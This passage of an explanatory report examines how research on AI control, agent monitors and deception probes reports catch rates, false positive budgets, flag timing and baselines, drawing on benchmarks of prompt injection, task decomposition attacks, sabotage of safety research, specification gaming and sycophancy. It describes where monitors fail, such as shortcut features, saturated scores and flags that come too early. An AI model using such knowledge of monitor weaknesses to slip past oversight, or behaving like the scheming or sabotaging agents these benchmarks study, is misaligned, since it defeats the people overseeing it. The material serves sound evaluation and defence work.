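Their main outcome measure is the share of responses that are both deceptive and unflagged, so a detector that flagged everything would get zero, the best possible score. They found that detectors trained on other datasets did about as well on this measure as detectors trained on the task. Reported without false positive rates, this result would look like successful transfer.

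### AUROC in early research

AUROC makes sense for a new kind of probe, before anyone has set a false positive budget. Natarajan and colleagues used it to compare 2,000 probes without picking a threshold for each. It also suits *AgentDecept*, whose 295 honest runs are too few to measure a very low false positive rate. But papers can use the same scores to report a catch rate at 1% or 5% false positives, with a confidence interval. The catch rate can favour the probe, as it did on BashArena.

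The evidence a paper needs depends on its claim. An AUROC well above 0.5 on new data is enough to show that activations contain some information about deception. A paper claiming that a probe could monitor real agents needs to report the probe's catch rate at a low false positive rate, measured on a new task with the threshold fixed beforehand. Both rates need to be counted in the unit that a flag would act on.

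## How AI control and agent-monitoring papers report performance

AI control uses oversight to try to keep models safe even if they may be untrustworthy. Papers on AI control usually limit false alarms first and then report how much harm a monitor catches, while papers on deception probes mostly report AUROC. Audit budgets in AI control are often around 2% of traffic.

### The audit budget

A monitor that flags everything gains nothing under such a budget. Auditors can read only 2% of the transcripts, so on average they see 2% of the harmful ones, as they would without a monitor. Some stricter evaluations give no catch rate to a monitor that can't stay within the budget.

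The 2% budget goes back to Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced AI control in 2023, but other papers use different budgets. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) reports catch rates at several false positive rates. Its step-by-step monitor caught 49% of harmful runs at a 1% false positive rate and 71% at 3%. Readers comparing catch rates from two papers should first check that the budgets match.

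The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) sets its main false positive budget at 1% of honest actions, or about 29 of 2,918. Those actions came from 110 honest runs, so the 29 flags could all fall in one run or be spread across as many as 29 runs (26%).

Other papers on agent monitoring report both error rates without fixing a budget. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a full audit by a language model caught 81.5% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones, while a version that audited only when certain rules fired caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. Discarding a random half of the full audit's flags would also cut its false positive rate to 5.9%, but its catch rate would drop to 41%. The selective version is therefore much better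 at that false positive rate, although it looks worse on catch rate alone.

### A benchmark with a 10% budget

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published by researchers at the University of Oxford in October 2026, applies a budget to misuse by outsiders. Its 6,219 transcripts of an AI agent using tools cover two threats. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In the prompt injection transcripts, the attacker's instruction is in a tool's output, such as an email.

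The benign transcripts for decomposition record 583 ordinary multi-step tasks. Those for injection record 947 runs in which the agent came across the attacker's instruction but ignored it. Another 1,644 transcripts end with the agent refusing a harmful task.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 are prompted language models and three are guard models. Each monitor reads a transcript as it unfolds and rates how suspicious it is. A transcript is flagged if any rating reaches the threshold, which must be high enough that the monitor flags at most 10% of benign transcripts.

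They describe 10% as a false-alarm budget that most of their monitors could meet. At 2%, their three main monitors would have had no result in five of six cases when run on Gemma 4. The budget therefore reflects what the monitors can do more than how many flagged exchanges reviewers could read. For the company with a million exchanges a day, 10% would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

### Monitors that cannot meet the budget

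Some monitors exceeded even this budget at every threshold. The benchmark marks them with a dagger and, instead of a catch rate, reports their saturation floor, which is the lowest false positive rate they can reach. The next table shows five of the configurations that ran on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor rates | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUROC | Injection: caught |
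|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| The agent's current action, given the transcript so far | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | † (63%) |
| The chance that the user's and tools' messages are malicious | 0.95 | 94% | 0.51 | † (86%) |
| The same, with eight worked examples | 0.84 | † (31%) | 0.50 | † (100%) |

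The percentages in brackets are false positive rates, so a higher number is worse. The monitor with the 86% rate could not flag anything without also flagging 86% of benign transcripts, but a reader who mistook that figure for a catch rate would think the monitor was fairly good at detecting injections. The monitor in the last row gave its top rating to practically every benign injection transcript, so any threshold that let it flag anything made it a flag-everything monitor.

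On Gemma 4, nine of the 14 prompted configurations missed the budget on injection and four missed it on decomposition. The floors of those that missed ranged from just over 10% to 100%. Whether a monitor near the limit gets a dagger depends partly on chance. The monitor in the first row met the budget on decomposition, but when the researchers redrew the test cases at random, it missed the budget in 12% of the samples.

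The high floors on injection come from the choice of benign cases. Every injection transcript contains the attacker's instruction, even when the agent ignored it, so a monitor that rates the content of the conversation is given malicious text either way. The monitors in the second and third rows both read the transcript so far, but one rates the agent's action and the other rates the intent of the tasks. That change raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.99.

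The 63% is therefore not a false alarm rate for ordinary traffic, where few transcripts contain an attack. Staff who want to know about attempted attacks might welcome these flags. But if a flag stopped the agent, the monitor would interrupt at least 63% of the runs in which the agent had correctly ignored an attacker.

Coarse ratings caused a different problem for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave only whole numbers. On decomposition, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign transcripts, which was over budget, and a threshold of 10 flagged none of them. The budget allowed some false alarms, but whole-number ratings left no threshold between 9 and 10. At 10, the monitor caught only 55% of harmful transcripts, although its AUROC was about 0.95.

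The researchers also found a monitor that had failed without an error message. Qwen3.6 27B, with its default settings, used up its output limit on reasoning before it reached a rating, and the software recorded the lowest rating instead. The AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.97 after they turned reasoning off. The number of distinct ratings had fallen from 303 to 10. Any evaluator can find this kind of failure by counting distinct ratings, which requires no labels.

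### Flags that come too early

A transcript with a harmful ending may begin with many harmless messages. Flagging one of those messages is a false alarm, but the usual catch rate counts the whole transcript as caught. A monitor that flags the opening message of every transcript therefore has a 100% catch rate, even when the harm comes later.

To detect this, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* labels a period of harm in each harmful transcript. The period starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag counts as timely from message 25 to message 68. The catch rate then splits into three parts:

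catch rate = share flagged early + share flagged in time + share flagged late

On decomposition, the configurations in the paper's main comparison caught 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts, but only 14% to 50% were first flagged during the period of harm. These configurations used thresholds derived from the test data, so the next table gives results for Gemma 4 with thresholds set beforehand on separate benign cases.

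| What the monitor rates | False positive rate | First flag early | In time | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious quotes picked out of the transcript | 8% | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 9% | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| The agent's current action, given the transcript so far | 13% | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 8% | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |

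The monitor in the last row catches 94% of harmful transcripts, but only 4% in time. Random flags could do about as well on timing. Suppose every transcript has 28 messages, the period of harm runs from message 16 to message 25, and a monitor flags each message with probability *q*. To flag 10% of benign transcripts, *q* has to be about 0.4%. The chance that the first flag on a harmful transcript is in time is then

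(1 − *q*)¹⁵ × (1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰) ≈ 3.5%

The monitor's flags still carry some information, since random flags would catch only 10% of harmful transcripts in total. It often flags the user's request just before the agent acts on it, which is one message too early to count. When the researchers used only the ratings of the agent's own messages, the share flagged in time rose from 4% to 16%.

Many of the other early flags are also defensible. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target's details, which their labelling rules deliberately leave out of the period of harm. Two more were on steps that were already harmful, and only one had nothing to do with harm. The labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote them, and a second model chose exactly the same message as the start of the harm in 27 of 40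 transcripts.

How much an early flag matters depends on what it triggers. If it stops the agent, it prevents the harm, and the limit on flagging benign transcripts still protects ordinary users. If it goes to a reviewer who reads only up to the flagged message, the reviewer may find nothing wrong and let the agent continue. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov count a flag at any step up to the completion of the harmful task as a catch, so their results don't penalize early flags.

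Timing was much better on injection, where the harm usually lasts just two messages. With a threshold set beforehand, the monitor that rates the agent's current action raised its first flag in time on about 94% of harmful transcripts.

### Flags on refusals

The transcripts that end in a refusal test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. Each one copies a harmful decomposition transcript up to a point, then has the agent refuse to continue. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it does no harm, so the benchmark counts any flag as a false positive.

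On most of the models tested, monitors that rate the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, using thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign transcripts. They flagged the agent's earlier preparatory work and almost never the refusal itself.

The monitor that rates the intent of all the tasks flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models where it could meet the budget. It usually rated the refusal itself 8 or more out of 10. When an agent refuses, it names the harmful purpose it has recognised, and the monitor apparently treated this as evidence of that purpose.

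If refusals make up a share *r* of benign traffic, the overall false positive rate is

*f* = (1 − *r*) × *f*(ordinary) + *r* × *f*(refusals)

If 5% of transcripts are refusals, a monitor that flags 10% of ordinary transcripts and 40% of refusals flags 11.5% of all transcripts. This is only 1.5 percentage points above the rate on ordinary transcripts, but the gap grows as more people try to misuse the model. An evaluator who calibrates only on ordinary tasks will not see it.

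Some of these flags could still point staff to an account worth examining, as with Karne's refused requests. But the refusal has already prevented the harm, and each audit of a refusal leaves one fewer for agents that complied.

### Miss rates and false alarm rates without a budget

Yang and colleagues' *AutoMonitor-Bench*, from January 2026, reports each monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate side by side, without setting a budget. Its 1,505 pairs each contain one misbehaving and one benign response. They cover safety violations (586), sycophancy and bias (481), and specification gaming (438), in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is set up or graded.

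Miss rates for the 22 models ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two. If each model had flagged at random at its own rate, its two rates would have added up to 100%, and the correlation would have been −1. So the models differ partly in how readily they flag and partly in how well they discriminate. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the models that best balanced the two rates.

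Overall rates can hide over-flagging on one type of misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3 missed 17% of all misbehaving responses and flagged 41% of benign ones. On safety violations, it missed 1% but flagged 47% of benign responses. On sycophancy and bias, it missed 33% and flagged 21% of benign responses.

Qwen3-8B over-flagged after sycophancy training, as a smaller model had. Yang and colleagues trained one version of it on sycophancy questions and another on insecure code, then tested both on specification gaming in code. The sycophancy-trained version flagged 85% of misbehaving responses and 79% of benign ones. The version trained on insecure code flagged 10% of misbehaving responses and 1% of benign ones.

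The difference between the two rates is small for both, 6 and 9 percentage points. But the version trained on insecure code is about ten times as likely to flag a misbehaving response as a benign one, while the other is hardly more likely to. The insecure-code version could therefore be of some use to a team with few reviewers. The factor of ten is a rough estimate, because the 1% rate on benign responses comes from a handful of flagged responses at most.

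The false alarm rates depend on how the researchers made the benign responses. For harmful questions, the benign response is the one people preferred in a pair of answers from an earlier dataset. The preferred answer can still be harmful, so some of the false alarms may be correct flags. For sycophancy, the misbehaving response always ends in a wrong answer and the benign one in a right answer. A monitor that only checked whether the final answer was right could separate these pairs perfectly, but in real use it would also flag honest mistakes.

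### Strengths and gaps of a fixed budget

A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate are enough to expose one that flags everything, but they don't always show which of two real monitors is better. If one misses less and the other raises fewer false alarms, the choice depends on how many false alarms the users can handle. Setting a limit on false alarms before testing settles that question. But the monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* answer only true or false, with no threshold to adjust, so a strict limit would leave many of them without a result.

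Scoring a monitor by an audit budget counts a harmful case as caught once it reaches an auditor, which also assumes that auditors recognise harm when they see it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones at one threshold. At a lower threshold, they flagged 82% of sabotaged projects and 73% of honest ones.

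The 82% would be misleading by itself, because the lower threshold did hardly any better than random flagging. Adding enough random flags to the stricter result to reach 82% would give a false positive rate of about 75%. If a monitor sends auditors 80% of harmful cases and they recognise only 51% of the harm they examine, together they catch about 41% of harmful cases. Whole research projects are unusually hard to audit, and auditors would probably do better with a single suspicious action.

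A budget also can't reveal whether a monitor separates harmful test cases from benign ones for the wrong reason. In a standard test of code monitors, people wrote the honest programs and language models wrote the sabotaged ones. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* trained a basic classifier on word frequencies in the programs. The classifier outranked 20 of 24 language models, with an AUROC of 0.81 against a median of 0.61. Another classifier, which was given each problem's difficulty, number of tests and description length but not the programs, also outranked 20 of the 24.

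These classifiers discriminate on that test, so they would pass a check for degenerate monitors. But they may be recognising who wrote a program, or which problems are easy to sabotage. The paper recommends reporting the scores of such simple classifiers beside the monitors' scores, so that readers can see how much of a monitor's score a shortcut could explain.

The source of the benign cases also changes the catch rate at a given false positive rate. With a threshold that flagged 2% of human-written honest programs, a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 caught 78% of older models' sabotaged programs and 61% of Sonnet 5's own. When the threshold was set using Sonnet 5's honest programs instead, it caught 83% and 74%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 17 points to 9, although the monitor and the sabotaged programs were the same. Part of this change may be due to chance, because the 2%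 threshold for human-written code depended on the two highest-scoring of 99 honest programs.

The Oxford benchmark has less of this problem because one model, Gemma 4, completed both the harmful and the benign transcripts. Gemma 4 saw the harmful goal while writing the harmful decomposition transcripts, which could have left clues in the text. When the researchers had 50 of these transcripts rewritten without showing Gemma 4 the goal, a monitor flagged 40, compared with 42 before, so such clues probably don't explain the monitor's catch rate.

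## Reporting results so that degenerate monitors show

Many papers on monitors contain the figures that would expose a degenerate one, but readers have to gather them from appendices and from tests of different versions. Reporting six items together would save readers that work. The table shows which degenerate monitors each item exposes and which ones a reader could still miss if they saw only that item.

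| What to report | Exposes | Can let through |
|---|---|---|
| The four outcome counts | monitors that flag everything, nothing or at random | a random monitor that was lucky on a small test |
| Catch rate and false positive rate of one frozen system | all three, because their two rates are equal | a random monitor that was lucky on a test of unknown size |
| Catch rate at a budget fixed in advance | flags everything (over budget), flags nothing (catches 0%), random (catches about as much as the budget) | a lucky random monitor, if there are few harmful cases |
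| Flag rate on ordinary traffic | flags everything | flags nothing, or flags at random but rarely |
| Precision at a stated base rate | flags everything and random (precision equals the base rate) | flags nothing, which has no precision to report |
| 95% intervals | random monitors that were lucky | flags everything or nothing, since both have narrow intervals |

None of the six shows whether a monitor separates the test cases by a shortcut, such as their length. Detecting this requires comparing the monitor with a simple rule.

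### The four counts

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), medicine's reporting standard for diagnostic tests, lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should include. One is a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the best available diagnosis, which for a yes-or-no test means the four counts. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a similar guideline for root-canal dentistry, explains that readers can use such a table to check the reported measures and calculate others, including precision.

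Many researchers ignore the request. Reviews found that studies reported only about 1.4 more of its items on average after the first STARD list came out in 2003. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than a fifth of 114 accuracy studies in *European Radiology* included the cross-tabulation. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since added or changed 18 items for tests that use AI.

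Some monitors can also refer a case to a person, so their results take more than four counts to report. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which allows, refers or blocks each request. In one configuration, its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only blocks did. It referred 68.5% of all test cases. Most of the referrals were correct, because about 70% of the cases were attacks. But an author could quote the 1.51% beside a catch rate that includes referrals, and readers couldn't tell from the two percentages that they treated referrals differently. A table that shows all three outcomes separately for harmful and benign cases prevents this.

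The table also needs to include cases without a verdict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) left one model out of a comparison because 21% of its output was unreadable. Under STARD, authors should explain how they handled such results.

### One frozen system

Both rates should come from the same model, prompt and threshold. Anthropic's 2025 abstract broke this rule by pairing the red-teaming result of a system that refused 44% of traffic with the refusal rate of a different system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş made a similar mistake in the first version of their paper, which presented the results of CASCADE's rule engine as those of the complete system.

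For a probe, the frozen system has to include the model whose activations it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking only AUROC would have missed these shifts. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to its target.

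The test cases must also be new to the system. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a statistical model built to predict a disease from 20 columns of random numbers, using data on 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease. When tested on those same patients, the model will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70. On new patients it would average 0.50, as any random monitor would.

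### Budget, traffic, precision and intervals

Under STARD, researchers report whether they chose a test's cut-off in advance or after seeing results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates prompt injection detectors, reports catch rates at a 1% false positive rate and says that it set the threshold on the same benign cases, which favours the detectors.

Reporting the flag rate on ordinary traffic helps keep readers from being misled by an unrepresentative benign set. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study of a medical test with only healthy people as controls may not show how the test will perform in a clinic. They also warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between settings, as a monitor's do.

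Authors should report precision at the base rate they expect in real traffic rather than at the test set's base rate. If they are unsure what to expect, they should report it at several base rates.

Intervals matter most when a rate is close to 0 or the cases are related. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), the guard model WildGuard flagged none of 51 instructions in two of the three harmful sets. The paper notes that the true rate could still be as high as 7%. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) resamples whole families of related test cases to calculate its intervals. An interval can also show that a bad result is unlikely to be due to chance. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that the injection detector DeBERTa-PI blocked 80.4% of benign inputs at its default threshold, with an interval from 78.3% to 82.3%.

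### Trivial baselines as rows

Readers shouldn't have to work out what a worthless monitor would score. Every results table should have rows for a monitor that flags everything, one that flags at random with the same false positive rate as the monitor being tested, and a simple rule based on keywords or length. The next table includes these rows for the test in which the company's monitor caught 60 of 200 harmful cases and flagged 14 of 10,000 benign ones. The results for the keyword rule are invented.

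| Monitor | Harmful flagged (of 200) | Benign flagged (of 10,000) | Catch rate | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's monitor | 60 | 14 | 30% (24–37%) | 0.14% (0.08–0.23%) | 2.1% |
| Keyword rule | 44 | 14 | 22% (17–28%) | 0.14% (0.08–0.23%) | 1.5% |
| Random, same false positive rate | 0.3 | 14 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Flags everything | 200 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

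The last three rows show that a catch rate of 30%, which looks poor on its own, is about 200 times what chance would give but only eight percentage points better than a list of words.

Wang and colleagues show that when a report omits the baseline of a monitor that flags everything, readers may not notice that some models score below it. In R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent transcripts, models judge which transcripts are unsafe and are ranked by F1. Since 52.7% of the transcripts are unsafe, a monitor that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell unsafe transcripts from safe ones to some degree.

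Adding a row for random flagging beside each model also helps distinguish monitors with similar F1 scores. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.70, and the published rates imply about the same for Llama-3.1-8B. But o3-mini caught about 55% of unsafe transcripts and flagged 3% of safe ones, while Llama caught nearly all of the unsafe ones and flagged 96% of the safe ones. Random flagging would get an F1 of 0.06 at o3-mini's false positive rate and 0.68 at Llama's.

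The simple rule tests whether a monitor could score well by using shortcuts. A common choice is a classifier based on TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, without access to a model's activations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on those tests might be detecting only vocabulary.

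Researchers who include a word classifier as a baseline can make more precise claims. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word classifier's AUROC was within 0.01 to 0.03 of its sycophancy probes' on a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. The paper concludes that the Gemma probes may rely partly on wording. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the main probe did significantly better than the best word classifier, so the kind of word statistics that classifier used can't account for the probe's result.

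A rule based only on length may be too weak. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) used 27 features that ignore meaning, such as sentence length and the rate of punctuation marks, and found that document length was a shortcut in only two of its datasets. The best rule depends on how the researchers built the test. In CASCADE's test set, 65.6% of the cases were texts inside one of five fixed templates, and a rule that looked only at the template would have labeled all of those cases correctly. Putting a text in its template raised the catch rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and cut the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

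### Net benefit

Doctors can always treat every patient or none, so a diagnostic test is useful only if it leads to better results than both. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a chart for making this comparison. It plots the **net benefit** of a test, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after weighting them by how bad they are. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the formula is

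net benefit = *cb* − *f*(1 − *b*)*w*

Here *w* is the harm of one false flag divided by the benefit of one correct flag. If one correct flag does as much good as 1,000 false flags do harm, *w* is 0.001. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everything has a net benefit of *b* − (1 − *b*)*w*.

People can choose *w* by asking how likely harm has to be before they would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the connection. Let *P* be the profit from acting on a harmful case and *L* the loss from acting on a benign one. Someone should act on a case with probability *p* of harm if

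*pP* > (1 − *p*)*L*

The break-even probability is *L* / (*L* + *P*), and *w* is *L*/*P*, the odds at that probability. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's break-even probability is 10%, so *w* is 1/9.

In their example, 10% of men have the cancer, and a test catches 40% of cases with a false positive rate of 10%. At a break-even probability of 10%, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies, and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0. At a break-even probability of 5%, however, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.053 and the test 0.035. When a better statistical model replaces the test, biopsying everyone has the higher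 net benefit only at break-even probabilities below 2% or 3%.

The next table shows the formula's results for the company with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges, flags 1% of the benign ones, and automatically blocks every exchange it flags. The figures are net benefit multiplied by a million, so they are in units of correct flags a day.

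| One correct flag is worth | Flag nothing | Use the monitor | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false flags | 0 | −10 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |

The monitor is the best choice if a catch is worth between 111 and about 99,000 false flags. Below that range, the company would do better without it. A decision curve plots the three columns over a range of exchange rates, so readers who disagree about how bad a false flag is can each look up the result at the rate they accept.

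Ranking classifiers by accuracy also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Authors seldom state this assumption. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers at two of them.

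A decision curve still needs confidence intervals. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the highest expected benefit, as a commuter would take the bus that is faster on average even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That is reasonable for a company that must choose between two monitors today. But a reader who wants to know whether a monitor discriminates at all needs to know how easily chance could have produced the result.

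### When flagging everything is the best policy

The strongest objection to strict false positive budgets is that some harms are so bad that almost any number of false alarms is acceptable. The last two rows of the table show that this can be right. Flagging everything has a higher net benefit than the monitor if

*b* − (1 − *b*)*w* > *cb* − *f*(1 − *b*)*w*

which rearranges to

*b*(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)) > *w*

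The left side is the odds that a case the monitor passed is harmful. The company's monitor passes 10 harmful exchanges and about 990,000 benign ones, so the odds are about 1 to 99,000. Flagging everything is better only if catching one harmful exchange outweighs 99,000 false flags.

Suppose each wrongly blocked exchange costs $1. Blocking everything then beats the monitor if blocking a harmful exchange prevents more than about $99,000 of expected harm. Help with a phishing email would rarely cause that much expected harm, but help with a pandemic virus might, even if most people who asked for it would never succeed. A block prevents no harm if the model would have refused anyway.

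A test set with a high share of harmful cases makes flagging everything look better than it is. On the *StepShield* test set, where 8.1% of cases are rogue, flagging everything beats the language model judge if a catch is worth more than about 230 false flags. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a catch would have to be worth about 205,000 false flags.

Even when a very high false positive rate is justified, flagging everything may not be the best way to use the monitor. If it gives scores, the company can lower the threshold instead. Suppose a lower threshold catches 5 more harmful exchanges a day and flags 90,000 more benign ones. That is 18,000 false flags for each extra catch, so if the company would accept up to 20,000, lowering the threshold makes sense but flagging everything still doesn't. In general, flagging everything is best only if the company can't identify any group of cases whose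 probability of harm is below the break-even point, and requests for dinner recipes will usually be such a group.

The case for blocking everything is much stronger within a single dangerous subject. If all 100 harmful exchanges are among 20,000 about biology, and the monitor has the same two rates on these, it passes 10 harmful exchanges and about 19,700 benign ones. Blocking all biology is better if catching one more harmful exchange is worth more than about 2,000 false flags. Anthropic made roughly this choice when it released Fable 5.

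Blocking everything means closing the service for that traffic, which a company can do without a monitor. That may be a sound safety decision, but the resulting 100% catch rate is not evidence that a monitor works. A company that accepts a high false positive rate should say how much it values a catch and also report the random baseline, so readers can tell how much the monitor contributes.

The argument doesn't apply to flags that go to human reviewers, because the formula assumes that the company can act on every flag. If its staff can review only a fixed number, flagging everything gains nothing, however much a catch is worth. Flores and colleagues distinguish the two situations and recommend measures such as the catch rate among the *K* highest-scoring cases when staff can review only *K* cases.

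### Auditing an abstract

Many readers see only the abstract. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, medical researchers have a separate STARD guideline for abstracts because so many abstracts left out essential information. The following abstract is invented.

> We present a monitor that protects AI agents from prompt injection. Across four benchmarks, it detected 99% of attacks, compared with 91% for the best existing tool. In tests on live traffic, it rarely interrupted legitimate work.

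A reader could check the paper with these questions, in this order. The answers are invented too.

1. How many benign cases did the monitor flag in the tests that gave the 99%? If there were none to flag, the result is compatible with flagging everything, and the reader can stop here. Suppose an appendix says that it flagged 1,980 of 2,000 attacks and 90 of 600 benign cases. Its false positive rate is 15%, so it discriminates. With 590 of 600, it would have been close to degenerate.

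2. Does a flag mean the same thing for attacks and benign cases? If referrals to a person counted as detections but not as false alarms, the reader should recalculate one of the rates. Here, a flag is any score of at least 0.5 in both cases.

3. Did the same system produce the result on live traffic? Suppose that test used a threshold of 0.9 and flagged 0.3% of traffic. At 0.9, the monitor catches only 1,240 of the 2,000 attacks, or 62%. The abstract has combined the catch rate at one threshold with the flag rate at another.

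4. When did the researchers choose the threshold of 0.9? If they chose it after seeing the results on these attacks, the catch rate on new attacks will probably be lower than 62%. If they set it beforehand on separate benign traffic, the 62% is a fair estimate for attacks like these.

5. What would the baselines score at the same flag rate? Random flags would catch 0.3% of attacks. If a keyword classifier catches 58%, the monitor adds little on these benchmarks, and attackers who avoid the usual words may get past both. The existing tool needs the same check. If it caught its 91% with a 2% false positive rate, it may well be the better monitor.

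6. How many of the attacks are independent? With 2,000 unrelated attacks, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from 60% to 64%. If the researchers made them from 40 templates, and the monitor tends to catch all versions of a template or none, the interval could be as wide as 47% to 77%. The difference from the keyword classifier could then easily be due to chance.

7. How many false flags come with each real one? If 1 case in 10,000 is an attack, the monitor raises about 48 false flags for each attack it catches, a precision of 2%. At the threshold that gave the 99%, it would raise about 1,500. Whether 48 is acceptable depends on what a flag does to the agent's work.

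An honest version of the abstract would state that the monitor catches 62% of attacks (95% interval 47% to 77%) at a threshold that flags 0.3% of live traffic, and that a keyword classifier catches 58% at the same flag rate.
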